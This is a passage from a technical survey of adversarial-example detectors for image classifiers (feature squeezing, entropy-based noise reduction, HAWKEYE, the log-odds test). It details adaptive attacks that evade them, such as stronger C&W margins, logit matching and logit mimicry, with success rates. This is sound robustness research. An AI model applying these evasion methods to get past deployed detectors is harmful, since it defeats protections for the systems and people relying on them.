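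Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it. Half of the L1 distance is the share of probability that squeezing moves from some classes to others. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so an image passes if squeezing moves no more than about 0.15% of the probability. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 57%, because squeezing greatly changes the predictions for many clean color images. An image classified there as a dog with 90% confidence can pass even if squeezing lowers that figure to 33%, which may be low enough for the squeezed copy to get another label.

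### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven static attacks, starting from the first 100 correctly classified images of each dataset. The simplest was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image. The other eight came from running four attacks with two different target classes each. These four were the three C&W attacks and the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels. The researchers left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it needed too much memory.

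Half of the images served to set the threshold and the other half to measure performance. The best combinations of squeezers gave these results on adversarial examples that fooled the classifier:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
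| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection rates are probably a little optimistic, since Xu and colleagues tried several combinations and reported the one that did best against these same attacks. The rates also depend on the false positive rate. When they compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that uses a trained network instead of fixed squeezers, they lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%. Feature squeezing then caught 61.9% of successful adversarial examples. On MNIST, with a false positive rate of 0.40%, it caught 78.8%.

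Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from every C&W attack, but only 55% from BIM and 20.8% from FGSM, the crudest of the eleven attacks. On ImageNet, it caught 64.4% from BIM and 43.4% from FGSM. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest detection rate is a better measure of security than the average.

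Xu and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that FGSM and BIM escape because they make larger perturbations. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they had already said that squeezing works so well against C&W partly because C&W succeeds in changing the input as little as possible.

Combining squeezers added little on CIFAR-10, where the 2 × 2 median filter alone caught 83.6% of successful adversarial examples, less than one percentage point below the full detector. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where detection rose from 81.6% to 85.9%, and on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding alone caught 90.3%.

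### Attacking the squeezers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one, starting with feature squeezing. Their attacker knows the classifier and the squeezers and builds on the C&W attack. They also defeated a combination of three trained detectors.

Rounding gives this attack no gradient. He et al. therefore ran the optimiser on the network without rounding, but after each step they rounded the current image and checked whether the network still misclassified it. Because this procedure doesn't steer the search towards images that survive rounding, they repeated it from several random starting perturbations and kept the successful image closest to the original. The procedure isn't guaranteed to work, and BPDA later gave attackers a more direct method.

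They also tried searching over already rounded images, replacing each discrete pixel value with a probability distribution over the permitted values. This search also always succeeded, but on MNIST at 1 bit its average distortion was 7.49, almost twice that of the simpler method. Part of that distortion comes from rounding the clean digits to 1 bit, which alone moves them by 2.57.

Median smoothing was easier to handle because a median filter outputs one of the values in its window, so the gradient passes straight through to the pixel that supplied that value. He et al. wrote a differentiable median filter and attacked it and the network as a single model, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with the mean blur.

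To attack the full detector, they ran one copy of the network on the original image and another on the smoothed image, and gave the optimiser the gradients of both, equally weighted. The rounded image supplied no gradient, but they included it when computing the score. They kept only misclassified images with a score below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu and colleagues had found best on MNIST at the time.

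These attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with the following average L2 distortions:

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding only | 3.86 (1 bit) | 0.945 (3 bits) |
| Median only | 1.29 (3 × 3) | 0.205 (2 × 2) |
| Both, with the score limit | 4.76 (1 bit, 2 × 2) | 0.601 (3 bits, 2 × 2) |

The median filter did not make attacks harder for an attacker who took it into account. On CIFAR-10, it produces nearly all the detections of static attacks, but such an attacker needed no more distortion than against an undefended network. On MNIST, a wider filter made the attack easier, with an average distortion of 0.612 for a 5 × 5 window.

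Rounding increased the distortion an attack needed, but mainly at 1 bit. On MNIST, the distortion fell to 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.43 at 3 bits, about the same as for the undefended network.

In the CIFAR-10 column, evading the whole detector took less distortion than fooling the network after rounding alone. This looks odd because an image that evades the detector with a score below 0.3076 will nearly always get the same wrong label after rounding, so it would also have succeeded in the easier test. The search against rounding alone must have missed better solutions, and 0.945 is only an upper limit on the distortion that attack requires. The other distortions in the table are also upper limits, since each is the best that one search found.

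The CIFAR-10 scores are the more damaging result. The adversarial examples that got past the detector scored 0.168 on average, while the clean images they came from scored 0.225. By the detector's measure, the altered images were slightly more normal than the originals, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

### The detector that He and colleagues did not attack

He and colleagues tested an early version of feature squeezing. The version that Xu and colleagues later published at NDSS lowered the MNIST threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029, used a different MNIST network, and added non-local smoothing to the detectors for color images. It also compares each squeezed copy only with the original, whereas the early version compared every pair of outputs. The 100% success rate is therefore not a result about the published detector.

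The new MNIST threshold makes the attack harder, but much less than a hundred times harder. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is practically certain of the wrong one before squeezing. To keep the score under the old threshold of 0.3076, the wrong class must still have a probability of at least 84.6% after squeezing, which corresponds to a lead of 1.7 in the logits. Under the new threshold of 0.0029, it needs 99.86%, or a lead of about 6.5. The threshold is about a hundred times lower, but the required lead is only about four times larger, because increasing an already large lead barely changes the softmax probabilities.

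On CIFAR-10, the published threshold of 1.1402 is far above the scores that He and colleagues reached. The published detector also rounds to 5 bits, which removes less detail than the 3 bits they used. Only the non-local smoothing might have stopped their examples.

Xu and colleagues ran their own adaptive experiment with code that He and colleagues had shared. They tested only MNIST because they had no version of the non-local filter that the attack could use. According to their conference talk on *Feature Squeezing*, the attack minimises the sum of three terms, for misclassification, distance and the detector's score. With the score limit at 0.0029, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, 44% when the target was the next class in order, and 24% when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. It took about 20 seconds per image, roughly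 60 times as long as the ordinary C&W attack.

Xu and colleagues argue that even these rates overstate the danger, because the attack could change any pixel by any amount. When they capped the change per pixel at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the first rate fell to 1% and the other two to zero.

That result does not rule out a successful perturbation within the limit. The attack minimises L2 length, which favours large changes to a few pixels (the largest change averaged 0.79 even in the easiest case). These perturbations were apparently clipped to the limit, rather than found by an attack designed to search within it. Clipping spoils a perturbation that relies on large changes.

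Still, rounding should provide some resistance on MNIST at this budget. A change of 0.3 cannot push a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the cutoff at 0.5, so an attacked digit and a clean one round to the same image, except at the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. The classifier will usually get the rounded image right, and when it does, the attacker cannot make the two outputs agree on a wrong label. This protection comes from the near absence of grey in the images, so it does not extend to photographs.

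### Randomizing the cutoff

An attacker who knows the exact cutoff can move pixels just past it. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the cutoff at random for each use, which would return many of those pixels to their original side. They also suggested using a different cutoff for every pixel, or taking the median over random regions instead of a fixed window.

Xu and colleagues also tested a random cutoff, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. The success rates of the existing attack dropped from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%, but that attack still assumed a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and so was not adapted to the new defense. When they changed the attack to target cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, the rates recovered to about 47%, 35% and 29%. For the hardest target, the 29% success rate was slightly higher than the 24% the original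 attack had achieved against the fixed cutoff.

The attack needed a larger perturbation. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.80 to 3.63 in the easiest case and from 4.67 to 5.76 in the hardest, and Xu and colleagues describe many of the resulting digits as unrecognisable or suspicious. Three cutoffs also only roughly approximate the whole distribution, and they did not try EOT.

In the talk, Xu and colleagues conclude that feature squeezing gives the defender an advantage in an arms race. They are more cautious in the paper, where they say that the method is not immune to adaptation.

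### Getting past it without attacking it

The doubts about the adaptive experiment matter less given *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018). Sharma and Chen tested the published joint detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the published thresholds and the same pre-trained networks. They attacked only the classifier, by increasing the strength of standard attacks.

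For C&W this meant raising κ, the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the others. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10, while Sharma and Chen went up to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. They also raised κ for EAD, a relative of C&W that also penalises the L1 length of the perturbation and so tends to change fewer pixels. They ran BIM, which they call I-FGSM, with larger budgets.

These are their results on 100 images per dataset when any wrong label counted:

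| Dataset | Attack | κ | Success against the detector | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | C&W | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| MNIST | EAD | 20 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | EAD | 30 | 95% | 3.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

κ matters so much because softmax probabilities barely change when a very large lead in the logits shrinks. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong one leads by 10 in the logits, and squeezing removes half of that lead. The probability of the wrong class falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, which gives a score of about 0.013. This is enough to trigger the MNIST detector but far too low for the CIFAR-10 one. If the initial lead is 40, squeezing away the same share leaves a lead of 20, and the score is far too small to trigger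 either detector.

The row for C&W on CIFAR-10 with κ = 10 also shows a gap in the original evaluation, in which Xu and colleagues ran only targeted C&W attacks. Sharma and Chen's C&W attack, like theirs, never got past the detector when aimed at the same two target classes with the same κ. When any wrong label counted as success, it got past the detector on nearly a third of the images at the same strength.

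The MNIST figures show that the adaptive experiment was weak. An attack that used the detector's score succeeded on 68% of images in the easiest case and 24% in the hardest. Plain C&W with κ = 40 reached 87% and 100%. An adaptive attack has more information than a static one, so it should never do worse when both can make changes of any size. When it does, the optimisation is probably at fault, perhaps because of the same lack of gradient that hampered Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout.

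Sharma and Chen did not test the claim about small budgets on MNIST. Most of their successful digits had individual pixels changed by 0.75 or more, and BIM needed a budget of 0.9 for its best result, which clearly damaged the images.

### Are the larger changes still hard to see?

Nobody disputes that a sufficiently strong attack gets past feature squeezing, so its defense depends on whether such attacks distort the image too much. Three groups judged this by looking at sample images, and they disagree. He et al. call a distortion of 4.76 on MNIST very small. Xu et al. use digits with average distortions between 2.80 and 4.67 to show how an unlimited attack spoils the image. Sharma and Chen describe their EAD examples, with distortions of 2.8 to 3.3, as minimally distorted.

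Feature squeezing forces attackers to make more conspicuous changes to MNIST images. Turning n pixels from black to white gives an L2 distortion of √n, so each distortion can be converted to a number of pixels. The undefended network can be fooled by a change equivalent to about 2 of the 784 pixels. Sharma and Chen's attack, using EAD at κ = 30, needs about 11, and He and colleagues' attack on the early joint detector needs about 23. Carlini and Wagner estimated that people begin to notice changes at a distortion near 3.68, or about 14 pixels. A person comparing the images would therefore probably see He and colleagues' changes but might overlook some of Sharma and Chen's.

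The same calculation gives a different answer for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, He and colleagues' distortion of 0.601 is less than 3 steps out of 255 per value, compared with 1 step for the undefended network. C&W with κ = 30, which got past the published detector on 78% of images, needs a little over 3 steps, and κ = 50 needs between 6 and 7. At κ = 50, the L2 distortion is 1.42, below the 1.74 allowed by the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, although some individual values change by much more than 8 steps. BIM got past the detector on every image with a budget of 0.07, or about 18/255, over twice the usual limit. Sharma and Chen still judged BIM's CIFAR-10 images to have minimal visual distortion.

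For color images, then, the extra distortion is measurable but offers little protection. It offers none when no person looks at the input, as in many automated systems.

### Variants with adaptive or trained thresholds

A similar detector appeared within weeks of the first version of feature squeezing. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, adjust the squeezing to each picture by measuring the entropy of its pixel values:

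H = −Σᵢ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. Entropy is low for a black-and-white digit and high for a busy photograph. If the entropy H is below 4, the method rounds each pixel to one of two values. Between 4 and 5, it uses four values. Above 5, it uses six and also smooths the result over a cross-shaped neighbourhood. To limit distortion, each pixel then takes either its rounded value or its smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original.

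The detector flags the image if its label changes, without using a score or threshold. Liang and colleagues chose the settings using only FGSM examples and then tested them on 21,673 examples from FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. They report a detection rate of 95.0% and a false positive rate of 2.1%.

As with feature squeezing, the average obscures weaker results on part of the test. Most of the test images were MNIST digits, and the method rarely flagged clean ones. On photographs attacked with FGSM, it flagged 8% to 9% of the clean images, and its detection rate fell from 89.6% to 78.9% when the perturbation budget rose from 1/255 to 2/255. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the method's main restriction is that it depends on perturbations being very small.

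Liang and colleagues also tested a version of C&W adapted to their filter, which accepted an image only if the label was wrong and stayed the same after filtering. It succeeded on 67.4% of 1,000 MNIST digits, and they took this as evidence that their method holds up better than the detectors Carlini and Wagner had broken. But for a low-entropy digit their filter is practically the same as rounding to 1 bit, and He and colleagues' attack on a network protected by 1-bit rounding succeeded on every digit they tried. The networks differed, but He and colleagues also put more effort into their search by restarting it from random perturbations, while Liang and colleagues mention no restarts.

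*HAWKEYE*, an anonymous manuscript, replaces the fixed threshold with a small classifier. It subtracts the logits of the rounded image from those of the original and trains the classifier to recognize differences that indicate an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, one such detector caught 84% of C&W examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it.

The manuscript also describes an attack on its own detector that replaces rounding with a smooth curve closely following the steps of the rounding function. This gives the attack a usable gradient, and it lowered the detection rate from 84% to 0%. Detectors that rounded more coarsely than the attacker expected still caught most of the examples, so the manuscript recommends choosing the rounding step at random, though it acknowledges that there are only about eight to choose from. An attacker could include all of them in the loss, and the manuscript's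 own attack on two steps at once evaded both.

### Feature squeezing as a baseline

Researchers still compare new detectors with feature squeezing. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established methods of its kind, but notes that attackers can design attacks to evade it.

These comparisons often use versions of feature squeezing that differ from the one Xu and colleagues published. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2 × 2 median filter as its baseline, with a threshold that allows a 20% false positive rate. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images. It grades the model's answers against the correct answer before and after squeezing, and scores the input by how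 much the grade changes. A deployed detector could not compute this score because it would not have the correct answer.

Results also vary with the network. *KoALA* (2025) reports that feature squeezing had low detection rates against both FGSM and C&W on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, although C&W was the attack that feature squeezing had originally handled best.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, found a case in which the basic assumption seems to fail. They applied squeezers to compact networks of the kind that run on phones and cameras, using 500 images and FGSM. On one of these networks, EfficientNetB0, a 5 × 5 median filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 44.8 percentage points and did not restore the correct label of any adversarial example. Squeezing thus seemed to have no effect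 on the adversarial images, although it badly disturbed the clean ones.

Mukta and colleagues see this difference as an opportunity for detection, but their proposed rule flags images whose outputs change a lot, which on this network would mostly be clean ones. Their measurements do not settle the matter, because an adversarial example can move from one wrong label to another without regaining the right one. The image-quality reading was also the same for every perturbation size, which they attribute to the network's internal scaling of the input, so the result needs repeating. They also mistakenly assume that nobody had tried feature squeezing on this type of network. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was a MobileNet, an earlier design built from the same kind of layer, and their detector caught 85.9% of static examples there.

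## The log-odds test: measuring which way noise pushes the prediction

The dropout detector measures how much the classifier's output scatters, and feature squeezing measures how far it moves when the image loses detail. The log-odds test, which Roth and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, measures which way the output moves when noise is added. They add random noise to an image many times and check whether it tends to raise one particular class's score relative to the predicted class's score. If it does, they suspect that an attacker has pushed the image out of that class. That class is also a guess at the correct label, so the test can be used to correct the prediction as well as to detect the attack.

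### Scoring each pair of classes

Let i be the class that the classifier predicts for an image x, and let j be any other class. Adding a noise vector η changes the log-odds gᵢⱼ(x) = zⱼ(x) − zᵢ(x) by

dᵢⱼ(x, η) = gᵢⱼ(x + η) − gᵢⱼ(x)

A positive value means that noise has helped class j. Small positive values are normal, since a classifier usually becomes less certain as an image gets noisier, and their size depends on the pair of classes. Noise may make dogs look like cats more easily than like ships, for example. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean μᵢⱼ and standard deviation σᵢⱼ of this change for each pair, using clean training images of class i and many noise draws. They then standardize the average change for a new image:

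Dᵢⱼ(x) = ( E[dᵢⱼ(x, η)] − μᵢⱼ ) / σᵢⱼ

Each pair also has its own threshold τᵢⱼ, which makes 90 thresholds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The test flags the image if any class reaches its threshold:

maxⱼ ( Dᵢⱼ(x) − τᵢⱼ ) ≥ 0

The simplest correction replaces the predicted label with the class j that gives this maximum. Here is an invented image that the classifier labels a dog:

| Other class | Average change | Mean for clean dogs | Standard deviation | Score | Threshold | Score minus threshold |
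|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Ship | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Noise raises the log-odds of the cat class more than those of the ship class, but the increase for cat is not unusual for a clean image of a dog. The smaller increase for ship is much more unusual, so the test flags the image and relabels it a ship.

Roth and colleagues test Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, draw 256 samples for each combination of type and strength, and decide by a vote across the combinations. They report that the single best combination, with fewer samples, worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster. They choose the thresholds that give the highest detection rate on a held-out set of clean and adversarial images while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. The thresholds therefore depend on the attack used to produce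 those adversarial images, although the rule is not defined in terms of any attack.

To correct predictions more accurately, they train a small logistic regression classifier for each predicted class. Each classifier receives the scores for all the other classes and chooses one of those classes. Unlike the flagging rule, these classifiers are trained directly on PGD examples.

Simply classifying the noisy copies doesn't recover the right label. When Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial examples, the true class's probability rose faster than any other class's at small and medium noise levels, but it never became the highest.

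### Adversarial cones

Let x be the original image, δ the adversarial perturbation, and η the noise. Adding noise to the adversarial example gives x + δ + η, which is the same as adding δ to a noisy copy of the original, x + η. The test therefore measures how well a perturbation computed for one image works on noisy copies of it.

Roth and colleagues mapped the probability of the true class on planes through a clean image. One axis of each plane followed the adversarial perturbation, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. When they averaged the maps over many random directions, the adversarial example lay in a cone-shaped region, which they call an adversarial cone, where the true class had a lower probability than on either side.

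Adding random noise is an effective way to move an image out of such a cone, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the perturbation. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a Gaussian noise vector is about 55 times as long as its typical component along any one direction. The noise therefore moves the image far across the cone but barely back along the perturbation.

Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the L2 distance to the nearest decision boundary and found that adversarial examples were slightly further away than clean images, at 0.37 against 0.27 on average. This counts against the simpler explanation that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary, where any disturbance can change the label. On the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, the two classes tied 43% of the way along on average, so more than half the distance PGD moved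 the image was past the tie.

The mathematics also counts against the simpler explanation. The test measures how much noise changes the log-odds on average, and in a linear model that average change is zero at any distance from the boundary.

Two other measurements help to explain why the drift should favour the original class. With a budget of 8/255, an adversarial example was about 13 times closer to its own original than to the nearest other image in the dataset. The other measurement concerns the features, the values in the network's last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features φ(x), so with wⱼ as the weights of class j,

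dᵢⱼ(x, η) = (wⱼ − wᵢ) · (φ(x + η) − φ(x))

The test measures whether noise moves the features in the direction that separates class j from class i. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations moved the features much further than random noise of similar length did. They also found that adding noise to an adversarial example moved its features towards the true class by more than noise moved a clean image's features towards any class.

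### Detection rates

These are the results against static PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
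| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Detection barely changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. On the 7-layer network, the test also worked well against attacks that Roth and colleagues had not used to train the correction step. It detected 96.1% of examples from an L2 version of PGD, with a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of C&W examples, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

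With correction, the wide ResNet classified 92.7% of PGD examples and 96.0% of clean images correctly. For an adversarially trained version of the network, the figures were 55.2% and 87.3%. But this comparison favours the log-odds test, because PGD attacked the whole of the adversarially trained defense but attacked the other network without its noise test.

Roth and colleagues tried attacks that took the test into account. The most effective was PGD with EOT and the usual classification loss, using 100 noisy copies per step and the same noise as the detector. On the wide ResNet, detection fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%, and accuracy on the attacked images fell to 56.0%, almost the same as for the adversarially trained network. Detection fell less on the smaller networks, to 75.5% and 81.3%. Computing gradients through the test itself was less effective.

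By their own figures, the attack evaded the detector more than a quarter of the time. They still called the remaining detection rate "remarkably high" and wrote in their introduction that even an informed attacker could not evade the detector.

### A gap under noise and a confidence term

Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in this evaluation, partly because it reported little beyond detection rates and accuracies. The claim was also fairly modest. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) compares the claims for 14 detectors with what the best classifiers could achieve at half the perturbation budget, and the log-odds test is one of only two detectors whose claims do not exceed that level.

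To find out why the informed attack had failed, Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two parts. Leaving out the standardization, the average change for class j is

E[gᵢⱼ(x + η)] − gᵢⱼ(x) = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = E[ zⱼ(x + η) − zᵢ(x + η) ]

s₂ = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)

The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class j before noise, which measures confidence, and s₁ is the average gap between the two classes after noise. s₁ is strongly negative when the predicted class keeps a large lead and positive when class j overtakes it. The sum of the two terms is how much of the lead noise removes, and an attacker has to keep it small.

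The following invented logits show how different attacks affect the two terms. The classifier labels every image a dog, but only the first image shows one. The others show cats. Suppose that the test flags an image when the sum exceeds 3:

| Image | Dog, cat before noise | Dog, cat after noise (average) | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 9, 2 | 8.5, 2.5 | −6 | 7 | 1 | No |
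| PGD | 20, 3 | 13, 6 | −7 | 17 | 10 | Yes |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 6.1, 6 | 4.5, 8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | Yes |
| PGD with EOT | 22, 2 | 17, 3 | −14 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Logit matching | 9, 2 | 8, 3 | −5 | 7 | 2 | No |
| Logit matching with EOT | 9, 2 | 8.5, 2.5 | −6 | 7 | 1 | No |

The PGD example's lead is still 7 after noise, the same as the clean dog's lead without noise. The test flags the PGD example because noise cut its lead by 10, from 17. The large s₂ reflects the overconfidence typical of PGD examples.

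The C&W example's adversarial class scores only slightly higher than the cat class, and adding noise changes the prediction to cat. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this change to the example's closeness to the decision boundary. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the noise also has to favour the true class on average, as it does in an adversarial cone.

Adding EOT to the usual PGD loss makes the wrong class win on noisy copies too, which lowers s₁ from −7 to −14 in the table. But the loss still rewards confidence, so s₂ rises from 17 to 20, and the sum falls only from 10 to 6, which is still above the threshold. Noise now removes 30% of the lead instead of 59%, but the lead is so large that the test still detects the drop. If the attack had stopped at a lead of 7 and lost the same share, the drop would have been 2.1 and the image would have passed the test.

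Extra confidence makes adversarial examples easier for the log-odds test to detect, although it helped Sharma and Chen's attacks against feature squeezing. The log-odds test uses logits, which have no upper limit, unlike softmax probabilities, so noise can cause a larger drop when the prediction is more confident.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The usual loss is not consistent here, because raising it past a certain point makes the example easier to detect. More optimization steps or noise draws would not fix this, since even a perfect optimizer would raise the loss past that point.

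### Copying the logits of a clean image

An attacker can control s₂ by giving the adversarial example the same logits as a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues choose a target class t that differs from the true class, take a clean image xₜ of that class and record its logits. They then use PGD to change the original image x into an image x′ that solves

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂², with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

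If the match is exact, x′ is classified as t, with the same lead over every other class as an ordinary image of class t. The loss is smallest there, so PGD cannot lower it by increasing the confidence further.

The idea is older than the log-odds test. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed a photograph by at most 10/255 per pixel value so that a hidden layer of the network responded as it did to an unrelated photograph, which they called the guide. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time, although the attack had not aimed for any label. In 71% of cases on the same network, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours among the hidden-layer responses. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the altered images' responses did not look unusual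 in any obvious way. Roth and colleagues cite this work in their introduction but did not test their detector against the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues ran logit matching against the wide ResNet with the budget of 8/255, using Roth and colleagues' code. Every attack fooled the classifier. The test detected only 17% of the examples when it used one source of Gaussian noise, and 10% when it combined ten sources. They attribute the lower figure to the thresholds, which have to change as sources are added to keep the false positive rate fixed. The ten-source version also takes a lot of computation because it runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image.

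Logit matching does not address s₁, which presumably explains most of the remaining detections. The next attack applied EOT to the matching loss, so that the logits of noisy copies also stayed close to those of the clean target image. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected none of the adversarial examples, even though it flags some clean images by mistake.

Roth and colleagues' informed attack had already used EOT, so the difference between 71.4% and 0% came mainly from the loss function.

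The attacker does not need to match every logit, since any image with a wrong label and a small enough s₁ + s₂ would succeed. But the squared distance is smooth, and minimizing it leads directly to a suitable image, so the attacker does not have to balance a classification term against a detection term. A poor balance had undermined Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout, and it may also explain why Roth and colleagues got worse results when they computed gradients through their test.

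Logit matching has since become a standard check. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tests its own detector against logit matching and notes that changing the loss function breaks one of the conditions the detector relies on.

### Mimicking the class average

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently developed a very similar attack. They used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-56 that classified 92.7% of clean test images correctly.

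They first built a stronger detector, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It takes 20 numbers as input: the image's ten logits and the ten logits averaged over its noisy copies. Such a network can reproduce the log-odds test exactly and can also learn other differences between clean and adversarial logits.

Their attack, which they call logit mimicry, copies the average of a class instead of a single image. For each class t, they compute two profiles from clean validation images that the classifier assigns to t. The profile hₜ is the average logit vector without noise, and h′ₜ is the average with noise. The attack then minimises

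α ‖z(x′) − hₜ‖₂ + (1 − α) ‖z(x′ + η) − h′ₜ‖₂

with α = 0.25, using 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The first term makes the confidence normal, and the second does the same for the response to noise.

This attack should work well because the test standardizes its scores. If the attack matches both profiles on average, noise changes the log-odds of x′ by the average amount for clean images of class t. The test subtracts almost exactly this amount, μ, from every measurement, so the scores for all the other classes are close to zero. Clean images vary around the average, so an adversarial image that matches it perfectly is less likely to raise an alarm than a clean image.

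Hosseini and colleagues compared mimicry with two versions of PGD that use the C&W loss, one with EOT and one without. Both aimed for a margin of κ = 50 over the other classes. These are the detection rates of the log-odds test at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Standard deviation of the noise, 0–255 scale | C&W loss | C&W loss with EOT | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
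| 13 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 1,275 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The neural detector caught between 81.6% and 99.6% of the examples made with EOT, more than the log-odds test at every noise level. But it caught at most 1.6% of the mimicry examples. All the mimicry figures are below the 5% that a detector would catch by flagging images at random.

The last row of the table supports the explanation based on s₂. With noise that strong, about 92% of the pixel values become completely black or white, and hardly any of the picture remains. The noisy logits must then be nearly the same for every image, so s₁ cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones with the same label. The test still caught 98.6% of the examples made without EOT, almost certainly by detecting their excessive confidence rather than an adversarial cone.

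The results at the lowest noise level support the same conclusion. Noise of about one step out of 255 hardly changes the logits, and the log-odds test caught only 55.4% of the examples made without EOT. The neural detector caught 99.4% of them, probably because it could detect the abnormal confidence directly from the original image's logits.

Hosseini and colleagues found adversarial cones around their C&W examples but not around their mimicry examples. For the C&W examples, the true class became the most likely one on average over a range of noise levels, which Roth and colleagues had not seen in their own experiment. The mimicry examples resisted noise nearly as well as clean images, and the true class never became the most likely. The cone therefore results from the attacker's choice of loss function, and an attacker can avoid it within the same budget.

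### Retraining the detector on the new attack

Mimicry examples are unusually close to the class average, so a detector might learn to recognise them by that closeness. Hosseini and colleagues retrained their neural detector on mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. The logits of these examples therefore differed noticeably from those of clean images.

They then attacked the retrained detector by adding its own loss to the mimicry loss:

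α · (mimicry loss) − (1 − α) · log p(clean)

Here p(clean) is the detector's probability that the image is clean, and α is again 0.25. The second term is large when p(clean) is low, so PGD moves the image away from whatever the detector has learned to recognise. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%.

Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attack and retraining 25 times. In each round they attacked the current detector and trained it further on 1,000 of the resulting adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. Afterwards they attacked the final detector once more:

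| Detector | Ordinary mimicry examples detected | Examples adapted to this detector detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once on mimicry examples | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

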